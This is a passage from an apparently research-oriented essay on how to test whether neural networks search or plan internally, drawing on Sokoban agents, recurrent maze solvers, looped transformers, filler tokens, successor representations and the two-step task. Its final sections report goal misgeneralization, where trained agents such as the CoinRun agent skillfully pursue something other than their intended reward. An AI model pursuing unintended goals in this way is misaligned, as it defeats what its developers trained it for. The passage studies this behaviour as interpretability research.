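Other kinds of search remain possible. The count for A* depends on its crude estimate of the remaining distance, and a better estimate could change which levels appear hard. The researchers take the weak relationship as a sign that the DRC and A* use different heuristics. The DRC also updates every square at once. In later work on the same network, Taufeeque and colleagues describe plans that grow a few squares at a time from boxes and targets in parallel, which would make thinking time depend on the length of the route. If the network extended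 several competing routes at once, extra dead ends might add almost no thinking time.

Some levels that seem to need thinking steps are solved with them only by chance, which also blurs the comparison. These levels affect the comparison with solution length too, but the trend there is clearer. DRC(1,1) does not show even that trend, since the levels it solved with more thinking steps had solutions no longer than those it solved with fewer.

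As with language models, a better test would use levels with equally long solutions but different numbers of dead ends. If the DRC needed more thinking time on levels with more dead ends, that would be evidence that it searches them one at a time. If it needed the same time, it could be searching in parallel or using a method that never compares routes.

### Levels selected by networks that failed them

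Most of these results come from medium levels. The agent already solves more than 99% of unfiltered levels, so a test of extra thinking time needs harder ones. Guez and colleagues selected harder levels by removing those that certain networks could solve. For the medium set, they used a DRC(1,1) without memory between time steps, which could solve around 95% of unfiltered levels.

The hard set consists of the first 3,332 levels from a medium set that a particular DRC(3,3) failed to solve in ten attempts. That network was trained on a mixture of unfiltered levels and separate medium levels until it solved about 85%. The hard levels are therefore hard for that network, but may not be hard for a search program.

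The filter for the medium set matters especially for experiments on thinking time. Thinking steps rely on carrying partial results from one time step to the next, which a network without memory cannot do. The filter is therefore likely to favor levels that need more than one time step of computation, so the gain of about 5% might be smaller on equally difficult levels selected another way.

There is some evidence that the filtered levels are hard for other networks too, not just DRCs. The replication compared DRCs and ResNets at many points during training. Networks of either design that did equally well on easier sets also did about equally well on harder ones, with DRC(1,1) a slight exception. If the filtered levels were hard only for DRCs, the ResNets should have done better on them than DRCs that matched them on the easier sets.

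But both designs build their answers from calculations on small neighborhoods of squares, so they may share weaknesses that a search program lacks. The researchers have published the A* solutions for their levels. A tester could group levels by the length of these solutions, and run A* again to group them by the number of positions it expands. Neither grouping would rely on any network's failures. Measuring the gain from thinking time within each group would separate the effect of longer routes from the effect of more alternatives.

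## Why extra computation can help a network that does not search

Extra thinking time helps the Sokoban agent, and longer written reasoning helps language models on puzzles of medium size. More computation can also help a network that does not compare plans, by averaging out random errors, carrying information further across the input, or completing more steps of a fixed procedure, so neither gain shows that a network compares plans. These causes should produce different patterns of gain, so a tester can often tell them apart from search.

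### Voting and checking

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with some randomness and gets each answer right with probability 0.6, independently of its other answers. A tester who draws n answers, with n odd, and takes the majority will be right with probability

Σ C(n, i) × 0.6^i × 0.4^(n−i),

where the sum runs over every i greater than n/2, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i of the n answers. For n = 5 the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 68%.

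Some problems, such as puzzles, also let the tester check each answer and keep any that passes. If a single answer is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of k answers passes a perfect check is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Answers drawn | Vote, each right 60% of the time | Check, each right 60% of the time | Check, each right 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 5% |
| 5 | 68% | 99% | 23% |
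| 21 | 83% | over 99.9% | 66% |
| 101 | 98% | over 99.9% | 99% |

Voting only makes the final answer more likely to be the model's most common one. It raises accuracy from 60% to 98% even if the model is a heuristic policy that never compares anything, but this depends on the errors being independent. If the model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, its average accuracy is still 60%, but voting over many samples makes the answers right on the first half and wrong on the second, so accuracy falls to 50%.

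Sampling with a checker is a search, because it generates candidates, evaluates them and chooses one. It can find answers that the model rarely gives, which a vote would discard. But this search runs outside the network, so better results from it are not evidence that the network compares options when it produces a single answer.

Averaging is a less likely explanation for networks that repeat their layers, because repeating a deterministic calculation doesn't produce independent answers. Looped language models run the same block of layers several times before producing each word. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of one such model, Huginn, at predicting the next word rose from 45% to 62% as it looped. In the paper's experiments, a majority vote over the answers from different loops never beat the best single loop. The best loop is hard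 to beat because it is chosen in hindsight, but a vote over independent, equally accurate answers would have beaten it.

### Carrying information across a grid

In a convolutional network with filters three squares wide, such as the DRC, information travels only one square per layer. Such a network may therefore fail on a large problem because relevant information hasn't reached the squares where it is needed, and repeating the layers more times can fix this without any search.

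Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained recurrent networks on small problems and ran them for more iterations on larger ones, applying the same four layers in each iteration. One task was to compute running parities, which means outputting at each position in a string of bits whether the number of 1s so far is odd. For example, 1, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 1, 1, 0. Networks trained on 32-bit strings with 9 to 11 iterations solved 25% to 35% of 40-bit strings with the same number of iterations, and over 90% with more. On mazes, networks trained on 9-by-9 grids with 20 iterations solved about half of a set of 13-by-13 mazes, and over 70% with five extra iterations.

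How far information can travel through the network explains part of these results. Spacing out the squares that each filter reads lets information travel further per layer without adding weights. In 36-layer maze networks, this change raised accuracy on the larger mazes from 23% to 51% with recurrence and from 18% to 27% without it. But distance can't be the whole explanation. Forty layers are enough to connect the first and last bits of a 40-bit string, yet networks without recurrence that had 132 to 528 layers never solved more than 53% of these strings. The recurrent networks had evidently learned a step that was useful to repeat.

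Schwarzschild and colleagues also scored the output from whichever iteration the network was most confident about, which favored long runs because each extra iteration added a candidate. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) obtained far larger gains without this rule in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. They fed the original problem back into the network at every iteration and trained it to make progress from partly finished states, so that it would not learn behavior tied to a particular iteration. After training on 9-by-9 mazes with at most 30 iterations, the networks solved 97% of 59-by-59 mazes and 74% of 201-by-201 mazes. Of the 26 failures among the 100 larger mazes, 20 had a single wrong pixel. One 801-by-801 maze took 20,000 iterations.

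### Solving mazes by filling dead ends

A procedure that never considers a route can run longer on larger mazes, just as a search that continues until it finds the exit would. Dead-end filling, for example, repeatedly blocks every open square that has only one open neighbor, except the start and the exit. The digits below mark the round in which it blocks each square.

```
########
#S..321#
###.####
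#12..X##
########
```

After two rounds, the square marked 3 is still open and the answer is wrong. After the third, only the path from S to X remains. Larger mazes usually have longer dead ends and therefore need more rounds, but the rule for each square depends only on its neighbors.

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) compared dead-end filling with the best maze network from Bansal and colleagues in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. Given 3,000 iterations, the network solved every test maze up to 99 by 99. The researchers then ran both methods on 143,000 mazes, some of which contained loops. A loop has no dead end, so filling leaves all of it open, even if one side is much shorter. The network's output matched dead-end filling on 98.8% of the mazes, including wrong answers. On mazes with loops, iterations beyond 30 did not change the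 network's output.

The shared mistakes are stronger evidence than the shared successes, because any correct method would solve a maze without loops. A search for the shortest path would have compared the two sides of a loop.

The network hasn't learned dead-end filling exactly, either. In training, every start square had just one open neighbor. When Knutson and colleagues allowed more, accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and extra iterations did not help, although dead-end filling solves these mazes. New networks trained on data that included a few mazes with loops were more accurate overall but did worse on larger mazes, and the researchers could not identify the algorithm these networks had learned. Extra computation can thus greatly improve the performance of a network that has not learned any correct general method.

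Chess puzzles are a better place to look for search, because extra iterations should not help merely by letting information travel farther. Information can cross an 8-by-8 board in seven layers, and the recurrent chess networks of Schwarzschild and colleagues had at least 84. Extra iterations still helped, though only modestly. In one example, the network's confidence was initially spread over several rook moves and a queen check, then settled on one rook move. Either comparing the moves or gradually refining an initial guess would produce this behavior.

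### Procedures without alternatives

Adding longer numbers takes more steps, because a carry may have to travel through every column, as in 99,999 + 1. A network that gets through only three columns will fail on this sum, but it will succeed if it runs long enough. Each column has one correct result, so addition never requires choosing between alternatives.

Running parities have the same structure, and the networks of Schwarzschild and colleagues settled the early bits first, then moved along the string. Bansal and colleagues flipped one input bit after their network had finished a string. The network corrected its output, and did so faster when the flipped bit was nearer the end, where fewer later results depended on it.

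In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers to simulate a Mealy machine, a device that changes state and emits an output for each symbol it reads. The prompt listed the machine's transitions, followed by up to 32 symbols. The networks worked out the result for the k-th symbol at loop k, so they could reliably report the last of 32 results only after 32 loops.

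The researchers also checked whether later steps used earlier ones. They took two runs with different opening symbols and copied the internal vector at position 8 and loop 8 from one into the other. In each of ten networks, the copy should have changed the results for 237 pairs of runs. In every one of these pairs, the altered run produced the correct continuation of the run the vector came from for the remaining 24 symbols. A plot of accuracy on the last symbol against the number of loops would show a large benefit from extra computation, even though the machine never has a second option to consider.

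### Meaningless filler

A tester can give a language model extra computation without letting it write any reasoning by inserting filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. The model processes every dot with all its layers and can use the results at later positions. The dots allow more parallel work, but they do not lengthen the chain of dependent steps much, because a fixed dot cannot carry a result back to the first layer as a word written by the model can.

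*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) used a problem called 3SUM, in which the model must decide whether any three digit groups in a list add up to zero in every place, ignoring tens. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify because both columns add up to 10. On lists of 12 items, a small transformer scored 100% with dots before its answer and 66%, close to guessing, without them. It learned to use the dots only when half of its training examples contained written solutions that split the problem into separate sums of pairs. Training on dots alone did not help, and written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones did not help in eight of nine runs.

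According to Pfau and colleagues, each dot could add up one pair, and the next layer could check whether a third item completes the sum. Twelve items form 66 pairs, so the network would generate many candidates and test them all at once. These candidates are combinations of numbers, not plans, but the method is closer to search than to long addition, so a gain from meaningless dots is not evidence against search.

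*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that large models can also use filler without special training. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on short systems of equations from 31% to 61%. One problem gives ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, among other equations, and asks for 3da − 79. Each value follows from the one before, so the problem can be solved without comparing alternatives. The intermediate values appeared inside the model in the same order as in an ordinary single pass, but spread across the filler. Filler placed before the question did not help, which rules out the longer prompt as the cause. The gain leveled off and then shrank with very long filler.

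### Loops that resemble search

Some networks may nevertheless use extra steps to search. In *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) trained five versions of a four-layer transformer to read a list of statements such as "A is B" and decide which of two candidates could be reached from a starting term. Training problems required 3 to 6 links, and the harder test problems required 7 to 12. One version answered directly, one wrote out a proof, and one processed six identical pause tokens before answering. The other two fed their final internal vector back in as the next input six times.

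Within the training range, the two recurrent versions were almost perfect, the version with pause tokens was nearly as accurate, and the version that answered directly did worse. On longer chains, the recurrent versions were clearly ahead. To find out why, Cheng and Zhang built pairs of problems that had the same correct path but differed in which candidate a few irrelevant links led toward. Redirecting these links strongly affected the direct and pause-token versions and had much less effect on the recurrent ones. The pause-token version therefore relied on a shortcut, even though it answered more accurately than the direct version within the training range.

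One recurrent version could use only the fed-back vectors when it answered. Cheng and Zhang swapped two links at a chosen distance from the starting term, so that the other candidate became correct, and then moved internal vectors from one run to the other. Vectors from early steps changed the answer when the swap was close to the start, but more distant swaps took effect only at later steps. This pattern would be expected if the network follows all branches outward from the start and then compares what it has reached with the candidates, which is a form of parallel search. But its accuracy barely changed with five or seven steps instead of six. A tester who looked only for benefits from extra computation would have taken the gain from pause tokens as evidence of search and missed the search in this network.

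Researchers disagree about whether pretrained language models search when they use this kind of feedback. Much of the argument concerns Coconut, a method that trains a model to reason by feeding back vectors in place of words. Its inventors suggested that the vectors hold several paths at once, as in breadth-first search. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), matched control models reproduced or reversed the patterns behind this claim, so the patterns are not specific to Coconut's feedback or training curriculum. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) reports that the model drops some paths before exploring them sufficiently. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) reports that Coconut can solve the original version of the reachability task without any of its extra steps.

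Differences in training may explain much of the disagreement. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* cites concurrent work in which models trained from scratch carried out a parallel breadth-first search, but models fine-tuned from existing ones did not. Cheng and Zhang trained their models from scratch.

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, argue that a recurrent model learns to search when it answers multiple-choice questions. The model first spread probability over the options and then favored one, and in 32% of cases it later abandoned an early favorite. Replacing the wrong options with implausible ones shortened the exploratory phase by 54%. However, a network that slowly accumulates evidence for each option without searching would also switch favorites, and would decide faster when the wrong options are weak. Still, changing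 only the wrong options is more informative than adding steps, because a fixed procedure should take just as long whatever the wrong options are.

### When a searching network gains nothing

The lack of a gain from extra computation doesn't rule out search, because the network may already have finished. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that networks trained with 10 iterations on 44-bit strings solved all their 16-bit test strings after 4 iterations. On strings and mazes of the training size, where accuracy was already above 97%, extra iterations lowered it slightly.

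Testers can't reliably tell whether a network is still working on a problem by checking whether its answer or internal state is still changing. Zhou and colleagues took a published maze network that kept its correct answers indefinitely, and froze each pixel's internal state as soon as the right answer appeared there. The network then solved none of 32 mazes. When they waited four more iterations before freezing each pixel, it solved all 32. Knutson and colleagues found that their maze network usually ended up alternating between two internal states long after it had solved the maze.

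Training can also teach a network to produce its answer at a fixed step but not to keep it afterwards. When Zhou and colleagues scored only the last result at the final loop during training, their networks were 100% correct at loop 32, 61% at loop 33 and 22% at loop 64. With the same task and architecture, scoring one randomly chosen position per example instead kept accuracy at 99.8% at loop 64, so the collapse came from what training had rewarded.

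Researchers often call this decline overthinking, and it affects networks of many designs. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* reports that the looped language model Ouro, trained with 4 loops, became less accurate with 6. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) describes the same problem in TRM, a small recurrent network that solves Sudoku. *LePlanner* (2026) describes it in a network that normally revises a plan of action three times.

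| Network | Best result | When run longer |
|---|---|---|
| State-machine network of Zhou and colleagues | 100% at 32 loops | 22% at 64 loops |
| TRM on difficult Sudokus | 62.2% at 468 layers | 58.1% at 1,872 layers |
| LePlanner | lowest predicted cost after 5 revisions | cost rises from the 6th |

LePlanner is the clearest warning because it was designed to improve plans but made them worse outside its usual range. In the Sudoku experiment, a network that kept a weighted summary of its earlier iterations reached 90.9% over the same depth. TRM passed on only its latest state, so it could lose earlier progress.

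A network can also get stuck. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) finds that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, another recurrent puzzle solver, settles on the first stable state it reaches, even if that state corresponds to a false solution. Further repetitions do not move it out of that state. Finally, as the budget formula implies, a little extra computation may not be enough to help a search that branches widely.

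### Controls that make a gain informative

A tester should measure accuracy at many amounts of computation, including less than the network had in training. A single comparison between 32 and 64 loops would have suggested that the state-machine network could not use repetition at all. The tester should also fix the rule for choosing an output before looking at the results, or choose the best number of steps on a separate set of problems. If the network can be retrained, varying the number of steps during training reduces the risk that accuracy will collapse. When Zhou and colleagues did this with one version of their network, it kept 97.9% of its accuracy at loop 64.

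Some controls test for a specific alternative cause. Testers can check for averaging by comparing extra steps with a vote among several separately trained networks, using the same total computation. They can check for execution by again using single chains of links, with as many dependent steps as the branching problems. If extra computation helps just as much on the chains, the gain on branching problems is not evidence of search. With language models, testers can put filler before the question to see whether the extra processing has to involve the problem.

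A test that changes the alternatives has to control more than the length of the solution. In a maze, for example, adding dead ends often makes the longest one longer, so dead-end filling needs more rounds even though it does not compare paths. The tester therefore has to vary solution length, the number of dead ends, and the length of the longest dead end separately.

| Procedure | What the number of steps depends on |
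|---|---|
| Dead-end filling | length of the longest dead end |
| Following all routes outward at once | distance from start to exit |
| Trying one branch at a time | total length of the branches tried |

As with the Sokoban levels, a network that needs more iterations when a maze has more dead ends is probably trying them one at a time, provided the other two lengths stay the same. If only the distance to the exit matters, the tester needs mazes with loops to tell parallel search from path tracing. When a loop has one long and one short side, dead-end filling never removes either, and a longer reach gives the network no reason to prefer the shorter one. If extra iterations lead the network to the shorter side, and the loops' shapes give no local hint of the sides' lengths, that would be good evidence that it compares the two.

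## Moving the goal or changing what is rewarded

A tester can also keep a problem's layout the same and change which outcome is worth reaching. A searcher should change course as soon as it learns that the goal has moved, because it evaluates outcomes when it acts. A heuristic policy should keep heading for the old goal until new experience changes it. Psychologists and neuroscientists have long used this difference to study animals and people, and have found several ways a learner can change course without searching.

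### Rats, mazes and levers

In this research, a choice is model-based if it uses a model of what actions lead to, and model-free if it relies on stored values or habits. "Model-free" also describes training methods, such as the one that produced the DRC. A network trained with a model-free method may still make model-based choices.

The test goes back to experiments on latent learning, which the psychologist Edward Tolman made famous. Rats explored a maze that contained no food. When experimenters later put food in one spot, the rats quickly learned to run there, so they must have learned something about the layout before there was any reward.

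Outcome devaluation is a more controlled version, and *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) calls it the traditional gold standard. A rat learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavor and another lever for pellets of a different flavor. Away from the levers, the experimenters pair one flavor with illness. They then let the rat press again without delivering any pellets, so it can't learn from pressing that one lever has lost its worth. A rat that predicts which pellet each lever delivers should now prefer the lever for the other flavor, while a rat with only a stored value for each press should treat the two levers alike. Having two levers matters because a rat that has been ill might simply press less.

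These experiments show that animals' actions start out sensitive to devaluation but can become insensitive after extensive training. If networks change in the same way, the same test could give different results halfway through a network's training and at the end.

### Six states and three learners

A small example shows what the test can and can't distinguish. Two paths lead to two rewards:

```
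1 --> 3 --> 5   reward 10
2 --> 4 --> 6   reward 1
```

A learner travels both paths until it knows them and prefers to start at 1. The tester then changes something and lets the learner start only from 3 or 4, so it experiences the change without returning to 1 or 2. Finally, the tester asks it to choose between 1 and 2 again.

One learner stores a single value for each state, its estimate of the total reward from that state onward. After training, the value is 10 for states 1 and 3, and 1 for states 2 and 4.

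A planner stores the links and the rewards separately. To choose, it follows each path in its model and adds up the rewards. This is a very small search, with two candidate plans.

The last learner uses the successor representation, an idea that *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* credits to Dayan. It stores how often it expects to visit each state in the future, but not how much reward it expects. Let R be the list of rewards at each state, let T(s, s′) be the probability of moving from s to s′ under the learner's usual choices, and let γ be a discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. As *Reward Bases* shows in a short derivation, the values of all the states are

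V = R + γTR + γ²T²R + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)R = MR,

where I is the identity matrix. The entry M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ after starting in s, with later visits discounted. The paths here are short and come to an end, so γ can be 1. The row of M for state 1 is then (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0), which means one visit each to states 1, 3 and 5. Multiplying this row by the rewards gives V(1) = 10.

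Suppose the tester swaps the rewards, so that state 5 gives a reward of 1 and state 6 gives a reward of 10. Or suppose the tester leaves the rewards in place and swaps the links, so that state 3 leads to 6 and state 4 leads to 5. In both cases, the learner should now start at state 2.

| Change | Learner | Value of 1 | Value of 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards swapped | Stored values | 10 | 1 | 1 (wrong) |
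| Rewards swapped | Successor representation | 1 | 10 | 2 (right) |
| Rewards swapped | Planner | 1 | 10 | 2 (right) |
| Links swapped | Stored values | 10 | 1 | 1 (wrong) |
| Links swapped | Successor representation | 10 | 1 | 1 (wrong) |
| Links swapped | Planner | 1 | 10 | 2 (right) |

The learner with stored values fails both times because it never revisits states 1 or 2, so nothing updates their values. The successor representation handles new rewards because its predictions of which states it will visit are still correct and only need to be multiplied by the new R. When the links change, it updates the rows of M for states 3 and 4, which it passes through, but the row for state 1 still predicts a visit to state 5. It then values state 3 at 1 and state 1 at 10, which is inconsistent because the only way on from 1 is through 3.

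According to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, researchers have traditionally taken success after either change as a sign of model-based learning. This inference is unreliable for changes in reward, because an agent using the successor representation can adapt to them immediately without searching through possible paths. The successor representation can also explain latent learning, which *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models this way. Swapping the links between states is therefore the better test for search.

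A learner with stored values could pass even that test without looking ahead when it chooses. Between the change and the choice, it could go over its memories and copy the new value of state 3 back to state 1. A network with frozen weights could in principle do this too, but only in its working memory. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a recurrent network that updates its policy from imagined experience. Asking for the choice immediately after the change leaves less time for such updates.

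### What people do

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues gave people almost exactly this problem in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017). Pictures of faces, scenes and objects stood for the six states, and participants watched the sequences without choosing any moves. Each of the 58 people in the analysis played 20 games. The rewards changed in eight games, the links changed in eight, and nothing changed in four. Before and after the change, participants rated which starting picture led to more reward.

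People's ratings shifted most toward the start that had become better when the rewards had changed, less when the links had changed, and hardly at all when neither had changed. Someone using only stored values would have kept the same ratings in every case, and someone using only planning would have adjusted equally to both changes. Someone using only a successor representation would not have adjusted to new links. A mixture of planning and the successor representation fitted the results. People also took longer to answer after the links changed, as expected if they had to calculate more.

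Another explanation is that people learn new links less well than new rewards. A second experiment, in which 88 people chose routes through the rooms of a castle, addressed this by changing only the rewards. Suppose a hall has two exits, and a player has always taken the one that leads to a small prize. A large prize then appears behind the other exit, and the player discovers it on trips that begin in the hall. No link has changed, but the successor representation for the castle entrance still predicts that the player will leave the hall by the old exit, so it undervalues the route to the hall.

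Participants changed their first move less often in this condition than after an ordinary reward change, and about as often as after a change in the available routes. Difficulty learning links can't explain this result.

A tester could test a recurrent network with the same three changes and measure how many thinking steps it needs to pass each one. If the network needed extra steps only when its stored predictions were out of date, that would suggest it combines a stored map with some further calculation, though not necessarily a comparison of routes.

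### The two-step task

Each game in a revaluation experiment produces only one informative choice. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) used a task that produces one on almost every trial. A participant first chooses between two actions, A and B. Action A usually leads to state *a* and action B to state *b*, but on 30% of trials the transition is reversed. In each state, the participant makes another choice and may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so participants have to keep learning.

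Suppose a participant chooses A, lands in *b* by a rare transition, and wins. A model-free learner credits the action it took and becomes more likely to choose A again. A planner raises its estimate of *b*, which B reaches more often, and so becomes more likely to switch. For example, let both states start with an estimated value of 0.5, and let the win raise the value of *b* to 0.6. The planner's values are then

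A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57.

The behavioral signature of planning is that the effect of a reward depends on the transition that came before it.

| Last trial | Model-free learner tends to | Planner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | repeat | repeat |
| Common transition, no reward | switch | switch |
| Rare transition, reward | repeat | switch |
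| Rare transition, no reward | switch | repeat |

Daw and colleagues found signs of both strategies in people's choices.

The original task gives a learner little reason to plan. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a model-free learner won on 55.8% of trials and a planner on 55.7%, compared with 50% for random choices. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also finds no advantage for planning in this task. A network trained on it could therefore do as well as a planner without learning to plan. Akam and colleagues removed the second choice, raised the probability of common transitions to 80%, and gave one state an 80% chance of reward and the other 20%, with the two reward probabilities swapping from time to time. In this version, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%.

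### A recurrent network that shows the signature

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, argue that slow training can adjust the weights of a recurrent network until its changing activity works as a second, faster learning algorithm, which adapts to each new task while the weights stay fixed. According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, the group's results included model-based behavior in the two-step task.

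*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), an earlier paper from Wang's group, describes such an experiment in detail. The network was trained with a model-free method and received its previous reward as an input. Each action led to its usual state 75% of the time. One state gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the state with the higher probability changed at random between episodes. The links between actions and states never changed. After training, the network's choices clearly showed the planner's pattern. Without the reward input, it performed at chance.

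The paper calls this a surprising effect but immediately adds that the pattern has other interpretations, and cites Akam and colleagues.

### Habits that look like planning

Akam and colleagues identified two ways in which a learner that never looks ahead can show the signature, one of which is a statistical artifact. In their simplified task, an ordinary model-free learner appeared to respond to the type of transition, although its calculations ignored it. A learner with a strong preference has usually found the better action. That action leads to either a common transition with a reward or a rare transition without one on 80% of trials, compared with 20% for the worse action. The learner tends to repeat its choice after these outcomes because it already preferred that action before the trial began. Adding a term to the analysis for the tendency to repeat correct choices removed the artifact.

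The other problem remains after this correction. A learner can treat the outcome of the last trial as part of the current situation. It then needs only four habits:

- After a reward in *a*, choose A.
- After no reward in *a*, choose B.
- After a reward in *b*, choose B.
- After no reward in *b*, choose A.

Model-free training can produce these habits because they earn more reward than ordinary stored values do, and their results exactly match the planner's column in the table. A tester can distinguish a learner with these habits from a planner by checking whether trials before the most recent one affect its choice, as they would for a planner.

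Akam and colleagues then simulated a learner that uses all its past results to estimate which state currently gives more reward, then follows a fixed habit for each answer. Its choices looked very similar to a planner's even when the analysis included many earlier trials, and it earned rewards about as often. The researchers could still tell the two apart by fitting a model of each to the choices and comparing the fits. This works only if the tester has already thought of the right alternative.

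The version of the task in *Learning to reinforcement learn* is especially open to this strategy. A reward in one state, or no reward in the other, multiplies the odds that the first state is the good one by nine. Every trial provides equally strong evidence, so the network needs only a running tally that goes up by one when a trial favors the first state and down by one when it favors the second. If the tally is positive, the network can choose the action that usually leads to the first state. Because the links between actions and states were the same in every training episode, it could have learned this last rule as a habit. The tally contains all the reward information a planner could use, and the network can act on it without predicting where an action leads. The result therefore shows that model-free training can produce a capable learner, but not that the network looks ahead.

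*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes another network whose choices resembled a planner's. The resemblance weakened after the researchers disabled one part of the network. This helps locate the source of the behavior but doesn't show whether that part compares possible futures.

Occasionally reversing the links makes the task harder to solve without planning. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version in which common transitions occasionally become rare, and rare ones common. A reward in *a* then doesn't always favor the same action, so the four habits stop working. But a network trained on these reversals can learn to track both which state is rewarded and which way the links run. There are only four combinations of these, so one habit for each is enough. Larger versions of the task would be more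 informative, because with more steps and states the number of combinations soon becomes too large for separate habits. Another reason to change the links is that the successor representation makes the same predictions as planning in the usual two-step task, as Momennejad and colleagues point out.

### How a finished network learns about the change

Rats in a devaluation experiment learn that the pellets have lost their value by eating them and becoming ill, but a network with frozen weights may have no comparable way to detect that a reward has changed. For example, if a network has learned to collect coins in a game, the tester could make coins subtract points without changing anything on the screen. A network that searches for routes to coins would continue to collect them, and so would one that follows habits, so the failure to adjust can't be used to tell the two apart.

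The tester therefore has to communicate the change through an input the network can use. Wang's networks received their rewards as an input. Other agents can get the goal from the picture of the board, and language models can get it from text.

### When a new goal is familiar

A goal-conditioned policy takes both the current situation and the goal as input. If training put the goal in a different place each episode, the network has already practiced reaching goals in new places. Target positions vary across Sokoban levels, so moving a target before play begins just creates another level.

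A heuristic can pass a test that moves the goal. In a maze without loops, an agent that always keeps its left hand on the wall will eventually reach the goal wherever it is, provided it recognizes the goal on arrival. Its success rate would not distinguish it from an agent that searches, but the length of its routes would, because it walks into dead ends that a good search would avoid. However, a goal-conditioned heuristic can learn short routes, so efficient navigation does not prove that an agent is searching.

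Keeping some goal positions out of training makes the test stricter. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner in training, the agents later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Training with the cheese placed at random within a larger region near the corner improved their performance on mazes with the cheese anywhere, but they still relied partly on location until the region was quite large.

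A network that succeeds with held-out goal positions has not merely memorized a place. It could still be following a rule such as "approach the cheese", which applies wherever the cheese is and may require no more comparison of routes than a habit of going to the corner.

The tester could also move the goal while the agent is heading toward it. This adds little for a network without memory, which responds to the new picture as it would to any other starting position. For a recurrent network such as the DRC, it tests whether a plan in memory changes when the goal does. A slow response might mean that the old plan persists for a few steps, even if the network made that plan by comparing several routes.

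### The agent that ignores the coin

The best-known example of an agent failing to follow a moved goal comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When they placed the coin randomly, the agent generally ignored it and continued skillfully to the end of the level.

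Success rates can hide this failure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels, that still got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the agent's path. The paper suggests the difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Any test with a moved goal needs a baseline like this. For theirs, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would run into an invisible coin.

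Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent remains capable but appears to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. It differs from a failure of capability, in which an agent gets stuck or dies. The distinction matters when testing for search because an agent that searches for ways to reach the right-hand end would ignore the coin, as would one that habitually moves right and jumps over obstacles. Ignoring the coin is therefore not evidence against search. Langosco and colleagues say that their paper neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimization, and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it.

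In a further experiment, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there, so the wall was not its goal. Yet the part of the network that estimated future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. If the agent had been choosing moves by searching for states with high estimates, it should have stopped there or turned back. This is evidence against search guided by that estimate, but not against search with some other objective.

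The researchers also tried a formal measure of whether behavior is goal-directed. It compares how probable a path would be for an agent pursuing some goal with how probable it would be for an arbitrary fixed policy. In a small grid world, the measure gave a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location a probability above 99.9% of being an agent. A policy that had memorized one route and failed from other starting points received about 7%. The measure can therefore distinguish competent pursuit of the wrong goal from incompetence. But a table listing the right move toward one location from every square would also rate as an agent, so the measure doesn't distinguish search from good heuristics.

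Interpreting the failure also depends on how easily a small change in training corrects it. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to follow coins everywhere. The same design can therefore pass or fail depending on a few training levels, and those levels seem unlikely to have turned a heuristic policy into a search.

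### Moving the goal that the agent actually pursues

After a failure like this, the tester should find out what the agent pursues and then move it. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. A tester could then move the gem and check whether the agent followed it. But the yellow line had appeared in random places during training, so a goal-conditioned heuristic could again explain success.

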